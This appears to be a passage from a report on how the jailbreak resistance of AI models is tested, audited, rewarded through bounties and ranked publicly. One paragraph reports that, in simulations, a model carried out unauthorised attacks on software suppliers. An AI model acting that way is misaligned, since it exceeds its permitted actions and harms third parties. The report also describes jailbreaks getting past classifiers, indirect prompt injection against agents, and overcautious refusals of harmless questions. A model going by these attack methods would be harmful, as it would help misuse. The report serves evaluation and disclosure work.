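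But nationality is not the whole explanation. OpenAI is as foreign to the British government as DeepSeek is, although OpenAI has a better relationship with it. The institutes regularly name American models when they measure capabilities, as in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a joint project with AISI from December 2024. A month earlier, they had tested the safeguards of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported jointly that publicly available jailbreaks got past the built-in ones in most cases. AISI has also published unflattering results about the behaviour of named American models. In September 2026, it reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

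Access probably explains more. DeepSeek and Kimi release their models' weights, so an institute can test them without asking permission and has no cooperation to lose by publishing. Publication is also less likely to help attackers, who can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model anyway. Seeing how the institutes treat American models with downloadable weights, or a Chinese company that offered them private access, would help separate the two explanations. Until then, the DeepSeek figures are good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but they reveal little about how the American companies rank among themselves.

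### The price of confidentiality

The institutes have a serious reason for their reticence. Private access lets them find weaknesses that nobody else would, and developers grant it voluntarily. A developer that expected to finish last in a published table could decline the next test. The public would then lose both the ranking and the repairs, which protect people even if customers never hear about them. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the UK government's press office that the purpose of the work was to find vulnerabilities and fix them before people widely use the systems.

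Publishing can also be dangerous. A New York Times reporter watched four of AISI's experts send thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the system. Until the developer fixes such a weakness, an attacker could use the name alone to choose which system to target.

Third, the testers see internal policies, known weaknesses and the reasoning of the monitors, and a company may share less of this with people who are about to grade it publicly. This is plausible, but hard to measure.

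Ranking developers by how long their safeguards last is unfair to those that give testers more help, because their safeguards will usually fall sooner. OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of its policies and live feedback from its classifiers, and AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours. A rival with worse safeguards that allowed only ordinary customer access might hold out for days and rank higher. The institutes' methods also differ. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the lack of common standards between AISI and CAISI.

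These arguments are good reasons to keep methods secret, to delay publication until the developer has had time to respond, and to state how much access the testers had, but they are weaker reasons never to name a model. In three sentences, OpenAI's paragraph on GPT-5.5 gave the name, the domain, the tester, the hours spent and the outcome of the retest, without helping anyone repeat the attack. If one developer can publish that much about its own model, the security risk of doing the same for every model can't be very large.

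Anonymity also has a drawback that grows over time. A private report to the developer doesn't raise the chance of exposure, on which Shapiro's model of reputation depends. It helps a company that already wants good safeguards but puts little pressure on others. Developers can credibly threaten to withdraw from testing only as long as they lose nothing by withdrawing, so a government that required testing of any developer selling to it could publish more.

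### Who decides what gets published

AISI has no regulatory power, as The Star notes, so it can't force a company to hand over an unreleased model. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position because they work under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Outsiders often can't tell whether a negative finding was softened or withheld.

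Two arrangements from late 2026 give evaluators firmer rights. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of the nonprofit METR had received access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

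If a company vetoes a report, outsiders can't distinguish a bad result from a test that never took place. With a redacted report, they can at least see that a test happened and, if the evaluator marks the cuts, roughly where the company objected. Limits on scope are harder to spot. An evaluator with full rights to publish may still have nothing to tell buyers about jailbreaks if the agreement covers only other risks.

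Brundage and colleagues want to replace such bespoke deals with regular audits, in which independent experts use deep access to confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims. They define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole organisation, and at the highest level the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. They think the leading companies should reach the second level soon, and that the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

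The failed retest of GPT-5.5 shows why this distinction would matter for jailbreaks. An auditor at a higher level would not assume that the version under test matches the one customers receive. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A jailbreak result might then expire whenever the developer altered a classifier, which would be inconvenient, but the old result might no longer hold.

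Under the proposal, boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and everyone else would receive a summary or a redacted version. The public version would follow a standard structure that sets out the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, so a buyer could see what the auditor had examined. To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would presumably gain business from the proposal, though others are academics and independent researchers.

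Buyers may misread the levels. A high assurance level means that the auditor could check the company's claims thoroughly, not that the safeguards are good. A model that can be jailbroken in 30 minutes could have a Level 2 audit that reliably establishes this weakness. The company could truthfully advertise "Level 2 assurance" without the findings, and many customers would probably mistake it for a rating of the safeguards.

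Companies would also need a reason to submit to an audit that might embarrass them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. They also suggest requiring developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks when they bid for public contracts. Either rule would mean that someone with money at stake saw the results, even if ordinary customers never read them.

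## Public red-teaming competitions and bug bounties

Members of the public also attack AI models for prize money, in competitions and bug bounties. In a competition, an organiser puts many models online and a crowd tries to break all of them. Because the same crowd attacks every model in the same weeks, the results can show which models hold up better. In a bug bounty, a single developer offers to pay people who can break one model or one set of safeguards. This can give a rough idea of what a jailbreak costs, because if a developer offers $25,000 for one and receives none, that is some evidence that it is hard to find.

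### What an unclaimed reward shows

In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring how secure a piece of software is by the market price of a new vulnerability in it. A company would offer a reward for a vulnerability and raise it until somebody claimed it. While the reward is unclaimed, it is a lower bound on that price, since apparently nobody who knew of the offer could find a vulnerability for less. Customers could compare these prices for two products without understanding the attacks.

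Outsiders can learn little from the floor unless they know how many people tried. Suppose a model's safeguards are so poor that each competent entrant has a 5 percent chance of breaking them. The chance that every entrant fails is about 60 percent with ten entrants, but only 0.6 percent with a hundred. Entrants who swap ideas count as fewer independent attempts, much as reworded prompts do in Kaur's correction.

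The size of the reward affects how hard people try. Someone who values their time at $150 an hour and puts their chances at 5 percent should give up on a $25,000 prize after about eight hours. The rules also affect the reported result. If the prize requires answers to all ten dangerous questions, a method that gets nine wins nothing, and the developer can truthfully report that nobody succeeded.

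A prize may also go unclaimed because the best attackers take their jailbreaks elsewhere. A criminal group might outbid the developer, and some people would rather post a jailbreak on social media for the attention.

### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run public competitions on its Arena website since September 2024. It had held 19 of them by December 2026, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a site where it also publishes its own tests of models. Participants had attacked 147 models in 8.5 million conversations and won more than $1 million, or about 12 cents per conversation, which is less than any developer would have to pay to hire skilled testers.

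In the contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, participants attacked 24 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3 percent of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4 percent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 230 attempts for an even chance of breaking the first model and about six for the second. That gap is large enough to be meaningful, but a persistent hobbyist could make 230 attempts in an evening, so even the best result doesn't prove that a model can withstand a serious attacker.

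Contests have an important advantage over fixed sets of prompts because people change their approach after each answer. But a crowd's average depends on who turns up. Gray Swan counted 4,508 participants and 157,308 breaks across one group of 26 models, but only 1,179 of the participants broke anything. The time the ten best entrants needed to break each model would be more useful to a buyer than an average over everyone's attempts.

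Participants do not know which model they are attacking. Gray Swan names the models when it publishes results, and by early December it had identified the hardest and easiest models to break in the November contest. Anonymity keeps participants from concentrating on a famous model or reusing a jailbreak already known to work on it. It also makes the contest less realistic, since a real attacker knows the target and can look up what has worked before. The published rates therefore probably understate the danger from attackers who do this research.

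Gray Swan redesigned the Arena in October 2026 because AI products had changed. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that most AI applications were chatbots when the site opened. Contestants often broke open-source Chinese models within minutes. They needed many hours to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but usually succeeded within about a day. This order roughly fits AISI's finding that safeguards are stronger where developers have invested in them, but it rests on the recollection of Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive.

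The new Arena focuses on agents, AI systems that browse the web and act for their users. Its opening contest offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post that another person's agent will read. Like CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, this can harm the customer, so developers may find good results in such a contest easier to market. But resistance to hidden instructions is not evidence that a model resists a user who wants to misuse it.

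Attacking agents also takes more technical skill. The top performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who happened to be good at tricking models. Fredrikson told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has since shrunk, and that Gray Swan has had to work to keep its community of about 15,000 engaged. The redesign adds beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into the company's professional testing work. If the best attackers leave, break rates will fall even if no safeguard improves, which makes it harder to compare rates from different years.

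Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up the $300,000, and Gray Swan sells its services to developers like these. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" and a stream of attacks for safety training. Its *Research-First AI Security* describes the Arena as the source of threat intelligence for everything the company does. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

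This arrangement is a little like the one in Gujarat, where plants paid their own auditors. If the money has any influence, it is more likely to affect which tasks Gray Swan sets and which results it publishes than how hard participants attack. Strangers competing for prizes have no reason to go easy on a sponsor, and would struggle to do so without knowing whose model they were attacking.

### Two Anthropic challenges with opposite results

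In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to find one. Nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype safeguards also blocked too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version.

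In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get past its classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. It offered no money at first, but two days in it promised $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The safeguards held for five days, then four entrants got through all eight questions in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid $55,000 in total.

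The crowd in the second challenge spent about 3,700 hours, not much more than the first had, but the classifiers were different, there were fewer questions, and entry was open. Software also told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a real criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic didn't change its classifiers during the week, although in normal service it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them. The second result does not prove the first one wrong, but a customer who had relied on the first could hardly have predicted the second.

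The challenge also shows why prize money is a poor estimate of the price of the work. For 3,700 hours, $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour, and most of the 339 entrants earned nothing, so they evidently came for the puzzle or the recognition as well as the money. At $150 an hour the same work would have cost $555,000, so hours are better evidence than dollars in a contest like this.

### The thousand hours behind Fable 5

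Anthropic kept using bounties to test its safeguards before release. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced an invitation-only programme with a top prize of $25,000. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it told customers that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing.

Details in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which runs to more than 300 pages, make the claim weaker than it sounds. Gray Swan and Anthropic ran two contests on cyberattack tasks. The 1,000 hours are an estimate for the public contest, in which people attacked Claude Opus 4.8, a model less capable than Fable 5 but with very similar safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. The private contest, on Fable 5, drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

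Anthropic lists several limits of these contests. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Identity checks and a short schedule reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5 percent of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. That comparison is probably better evidence of progress than the unclaimed prize, because it used the same attacker on both models.

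Specialist teams got further than the crowd. Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, worked on Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards. After five days of adapting an earlier method, it got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

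AISI warned that the time and effort it spent do not show how Fable 5 compares with other models. Still, a buyer who has heard about the 1,000 hours should not conclude that experts would need nearly that long to make progress. Anthropic itself expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

Anthropic also found that a prize can be too hard to win. It continued the private contest as hourly paid work, partly because of the difficulty and partly to keep participants engaged. This limits Schechter's idea, because people with a small chance of winning stop trying as safeguards improve, and the prize stops producing evidence once nobody is trying to win it.

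### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI has changed the task and the prize in its biological misuse bounty. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize at $25,000 but cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme private and ongoing, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top prize to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

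The higher prize does not establish that jailbreaks had become harder to find. OpenAI may have raised it because nobody could win it, or because too few good people had applied, and the company's July announcement did not give the number of entrants, hours or winners. Answering five questions is also easier than answering ten, unless the questions themselves got harder.

Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses whom to admit. Those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the April 2026 terms, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a winner could not freely tell the public that the safeguards had failed.

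A separate OpenAI bounty, for harm caused by agents, shows how hard it is to interpret a lack of winners. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted only six rewarded reports since the programme began in July 2025. Recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The essay considers robust systems the most likely explanation, but notes that low awareness of the programme or stingy judging would produce the same record. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or why.

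The same programme requires an attack to work at least half the time, but a real attacker can use a less reliable method and try again.

### Who gets in, who judges and who may talk

The fullest criticism of these programmes is *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Both would benefit from friendlier rules for testers, but they also know the current rules first-hand.

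They first complain that most developers offer no proper way to report a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic have bounties, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

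Existing bounties admit people by application. Vetting is sensible when the task is to extract instructions for a biological weapon, but it leaves rejected applicants with no safe place to report a biological jailbreak. It also makes an unclaimed prize weaker evidence of robustness, because the Melbourne lawyer might never have been admitted.

Confidentiality agreements put off some of the people who would be admitted. Anthropic's biology programme bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. It is also unclear whether participants who find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's bounty but thought such an agreement "a lot to ask".

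Developers also grade the submissions, often against criteria that entrants cannot see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to play down what entrants find, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attack. The dispute after Fable 5's launch showed this risk. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic, judging its own product, ruled that a researcher's examples gave no meaningful help to an attacker, though the company may well have been right.

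Different judges can reach very different totals for the same model. 0DIN, an outside bounty programme, reported eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, while Anthropic had announced no universal ones. Both statements can be true, since a jailbreak need not be universal, but a customer who sees both numbers will have trouble interpreting them. A shared scale would help, and OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it was working with industry partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks.

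### The case for secrecy and the clearinghouse proposal

Developers have good reason to want jailbreaks kept confidential, because publishing one helps attackers. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a technique that is already public the highest score for how easily an attacker could obtain it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. On this scale, an entrant who posts a winning prompt online makes the jailbreak more severe.

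The argument for secrecy is strongest before a fix, but it still applies afterwards. When a software company patches a flaw, the details usually become less useful to attackers as customers install the patch. But a fix for one jailbreak may leave similar ones working, as AISI expected with GPT-5.6, and a full description could help someone find them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay secret, and ask only that researchers be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

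Anthropic already allows something close to this for cyberattacks. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the findings at a time coordinated with the company, and tell other affected developers. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the US government's order in June, rather than to any difference in danger between cyber and biology jailbreaks. If they are right, the company could run its biology programme similarly.

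One proposal is to eventually hand jailbreak reporting to an independent clearinghouse. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade the submissions on one scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the problem. The researcher would then receive public credit and a bounty from a fund that the developers pay into. The clearinghouse would also publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time to a fix.

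The CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

A common fund would move AI testing closer to the reformed audits in Gujarat, where a central pool paid the auditors. It would also take grading away from the company that has most to lose from a high grade. However, a popular model attracts more attackers, so publishing a raw count of jailbreaks could make the most thoroughly tested model look like the weakest. The time to a fix would be easier to compare, and it would reflect effort more than luck because it is largely under the developer's control.

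### Whom the contests inform

At present the contests mainly inform developers. Anthropic collected about 100,000 attempts on its safeguards from one bounty but gave its customers only a sentence about it in a launch announcement. The contests make models safer, but they do little to help a buyer choose between two companies, because each developer sets its own task, chooses who can take part and decides what to report.

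The Arena is more useful to customers because Gray Swan names the models and the same crowd attacks them all. A buyer can use the results to avoid the weakest models, but they are less useful for choosing among the strongest.

In principle, a bounty could work like Grossman's guarantee, which only a good manufacturer can offer cheaply. A developer would rarely have to pay if its safeguards were strong, but would pay repeatedly if they were weak. Current prizes are too small to make this difference matter. Twenty payments of $50,000 total $1 million, which would be negligible for a leading AI company, and OpenAI's April 2026 terms required it to pay the full prize only to the first winner. Public embarrassment would hurt a weak developer far more than paying the prizes, but confidentiality agreements largely protect it from that.

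## Published rankings of jailbreak resistance

Anyone who hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement can buy ordinary access to several companies' models, attack them all and publish the results side by side. By December 2026, four organisations were publishing such rankings under the models' real names. The rankings mostly identify the same weak models but often order the rest differently, partly because each measures something different.

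### Counting universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard on July 29, 2026. Timm and colleagues had sent the same attacks to the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber). Half the requests state a harmful purpose openly. The other half, which outside specialists reviewed, ask for technical information with little or no legitimate use in the form requested.

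The team tried 1,500 attacks, 1,000 assembled at random by software and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Only attacks that did well on smaller samples were tested on all 72 requests in a domain, and those that worked on more than three quarters of the requests counted as universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Harmful requests answered with no jailbreak at all |
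|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 15 of 360 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 1 of 360 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | 1 of 360 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 of 360 |

The last column shows that plain requests are a poor test of resistance to attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered only one of 360 requests, even with ten tries at each. Yet 249 of the 1,500 attacks were universal jailbreaks for Gemini, and none were for GPT-5.6 Sol.

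The order of the two weak models is unlikely to be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, 5 to 8 percent of all random attacks from this pool would be universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 1.1 to 2.8 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The random and expert-chosen attacks also exposed the same weak points, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains.

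The dollar figures are harder to interpret. The $58 average is the money spent on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. A second estimate, corrected for near-duplicates, is $102 to $206 in each of the four domains where random search broke the model. For its cyber safeguards, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24, while the technical report's table gives $206. The lower figure is apparently the simple average and the higher one the corrected estimate. The ranking is the same either way, but a buyer who compared one model's average with another's corrected estimate could be badly misled.

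FAR.AI's automated graders missed nearly a quarter of successful jailbreaks. The miss rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7 percent) and the older Grok 4.3 (23 percent), so these errors probably did not affect the ranking of the weak models.

Grading errors are more of a concern for the models that scored zero. The graders run on GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. In a check of 100 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, human labellers marked five as jailbreaks that the graders had missed. Reviewers who didn't know the earlier verdicts then re-examined the five and decided that none was a jailbreak. This is reassuring, but the disagreement shows that a score of zero depends partly on what people count as a jailbreak.

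Grok 4.5 did much better in biology than elsewhere. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against its biology safeguards, although ten of the expert-chosen attacks had been universal against Grok 4.3's. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said biology safeguards are often stronger because developers' voluntary commitments focused on biology first, safeguards take about a year to get ready, and dangerous questions are easier to separate from legitimate ones in biology than in chemistry. This fits AISI's view that safeguards are strong where developers have put in the effort.

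### A floor built from what rivals already do

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds can reliably elicit practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard.

The standard relies on defences that developers have described publicly and that more than one of them already uses, so a developer that fails can't argue that passing is impossible. Passing still takes considerable work. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic had deployed by May 2025 and OpenAI by July 2025.

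A pass mark usually gives producers no reason to exceed it, as Albano and Lizzeri's model of certification suggests. FAR.AI may partly avoid this problem because it plans to raise its standard as safeguards improve. A developer that deploys a better defence could then make the test harder for its rivals. FAR.AI also suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, which would give developers a reason to meet it even if private customers never looked at the ranking.

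### The chance that one attempt succeeds

FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on at least three quarters of the requests. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker instead estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. The company's researchers write the test items, keep them private, and run them on new models as single messages and as longer conversations. By early December 2026, Gray Swan had results on chemical and biological misuse for 54 models, including three released in November.

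| Model | Chance of a break per attempt, chemical | Chance of a break per attempt, biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models are ahead of Google's here, as they were in FAR.AI's test of an earlier generation, but the gap looks much smaller. GPT-6.2 Astra is about four times as resistant as Gemini 4 Neon to chemical attacks, whereas FAR.AI's costs for the two companies' earlier models differed at least fiftyfold. The two tests covered different models and also used different measures. An occasional success raises a model's break rate without adding to its count of universal jailbreaks.

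Ranking models by average attack success rate can give the opposite order from ranking them by number of universal jailbreaks. If each of 1,000 attacks works on 60 percent of requests to one model, that model has an average success rate of 60 percent but no universal jailbreaks. If 20 attacks work on 80 percent of requests to a second model and the other 980 never work, the second model has an average of only 1.6 percent but 20 universal jailbreaks. An attacker who wants a single answer would do better with the first model, while one who needs reliable help with a long project might prefer the second.

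Jailbreaks succeeded more often on biology than on chemistry for all three models in the table, the opposite of what FAR.AI found in the two weak models it tested. Developers may have improved their chemistry safeguards since July, or Gray Swan's biology requests may be easier to get answered. The tracker's figures are therefore better for comparing models within a domain than for deciding which domain a developer protects best.

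### Giving credit for harmless answers

A model that refused everything would come first in both of these rankings. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index designed to prevent this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, launched it on December 1, 2026, with 56 models. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals because the harms are so serious.

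The weights a ranking gives to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 98 percent of harmful requests and answers 70 percent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90 percent and answers 95 percent. If refusals count twice as much as answers, B wins by 91.7 to 88.7. If they count four times as much, A wins by 92.4 to 91. A help desk would probably prefer B, while a regulator worried about weapons would prefer A.

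Claude Fable 5 shows why a buyer might want to see both halves of the score. When Timm and colleagues sent it harmful requests with no jailbreak, its filters blocked every one before the model began to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks, but at most a fifth in the other domains, where nearly all refusals came from the model itself. Anthropic says it gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than its earlier models, which means more false positives. When Gleave asked it how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. FAR.AI's ranking does not penalise such mistakes, but the Safety Index does if they occur among its harmless requests.

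However, the Safety Index is a weaker test of jailbreaks. Four of its five components are public evaluations, and Artificial Analysis built the fifth specifically to check whether refusals hold up under common attack methods. A model could therefore do well mainly by declining plain requests, which all four models in FAR.AI's test almost always did. The index also combines weapons and cyberattacks with self-harm and child safety, so two models with equal scores may have different weaknesses.

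Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs downloadable models on its own machines without added filters. Testing without filters is a sensible way to estimate what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, but it may understate the jailbreak resistance of the same model when a company offers it behind filters that users can't switch off.

### An index that changes every month

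The security company F5 has published its Comprehensive AI Security Index, or CASI, roughly monthly since the autumn of 2025. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) describes it as a measure of how easily common attacks can make a model produce harmful or policy-violating output, with higher scores for more resistant models. F5 runs the tests with its own red-teaming product. It lists a performance measure and a cost figure beside each model's security score, so a buyer can weigh all three.

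F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first of 31 models, with a score of 98.01, and Grok 4.5 last, with 45.20. Capability was a poor predictor of security. GLM-5.2 ranked fourth on capability but 24th on CASI, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked sixth on capability but 28th on CASI.

CASI scores have also moved a great deal from month to month, even for models that were already on sale.

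| Model | May 2026 | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.11 | 82.93 | 82.68 | 92.37 |

A change in F5's test is a simpler explanation for the lower June scores than a change in the models, since three companies are unlikely to have weakened their safeguards in June and restored them by August. F5 sometimes adds new attacks, as it did in October 2025. But in its June commentary, F5 treated the lower scores as changes in the models, describing Alibaba's Qwen family as "surrendering ten to eighteen points each". A buyer who accepted this might have dropped Qwen for a fault that was partly or wholly in the test.

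The models' rankings changed along with their scores. GPT-5.4 Nano was four points ahead of GPT-5.4 Mini in May and eight points behind it in June. The top three models in the August table were within 0.61 points of one another, although Claude Haiku 4.5's score had moved by nearly five points since July. F5 itself calls Fable 5's lead thinner than it looks.

Some of the published tables are hard to trust for simpler reasons. The February and April 2026 tables list the same ten models with identical scores to two decimal places, although the March scores were different. One of the two is probably a publishing error. F5 also ranks models by how well they resist attacks when working as agents, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored exactly 94.57 on that list every month from November 2025 to June 2026. F5 apparently carried the old result forward, so buyers can't always tell from the month at the top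 of a table when the test took place.

The monthly tables also list only the ten best models, which suits the developers near the top. But a ranking is most reliable for identifying weak models, and buyers have to look for those in F5's commentary.

CASI gives some idea of how long one developer's good result lasts. Grok 3 had scored as low as 17.94, but Grok 4.20 scored 89.61 and ranked sixth in April 2026. F5 could not tell whether the improvement would hold. By August, the newer Grok 4.5 ranked last. Changes in the test may explain part of the difference in scores, but probably not a fall from near the top to last place. A customer who used the April result to judge the next Grok model would have been wrong.

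### The same models in different rankings

FAR.AI and F5 tested several of the same models in the summer of 2026, so their results can be compared directly to see whether different testers agree.

| Model | FAR.AI: universal jailbreaks among 1,500 attacks | F5's CASI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 98.01 (August) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 89.67 (July) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 78.47 (July) |
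| Grok 4.5 | 448 | 45.20 (August) |

Both rankings put Claude Fable 5 at or near the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In both, Grok 4.5 was no improvement overall on Grok 4.3. F5 gave Grok 4.3 a score of 70.28, and Timm and colleagues found fewer universal jailbreaks of that model by random search. This agreement is good evidence that Grok 4.5's safeguards were weak, because the two organisations used different attacks, requests and scoring methods.

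They differ on the models in between. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks of either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so its test can't rank one above the other, while F5 put Opus 11 points ahead in July. F5 also ranked Qwen3.5-397B above GPT-5.5 that month. But anyone can download Qwen's weights, and Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break such a model, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models can take a determined expert weeks. Qwen may resist common attacks better in its standard form, as its CASI score suggests, but a government worried about skilled attackers would be wrong to conclude that it is safer than GPT-5.5.

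An older comparison shows the same pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists results from a Stanford benchmark that covers a broad range of safety risks rather than jailbreaks specifically. F5 tested four of the same models that autumn.

| Model | Stanford score (maximum 1) | F5's CASI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 80.31 (November) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 95.86 (November) |
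| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 72.60 (November) |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 76.06 (October) |

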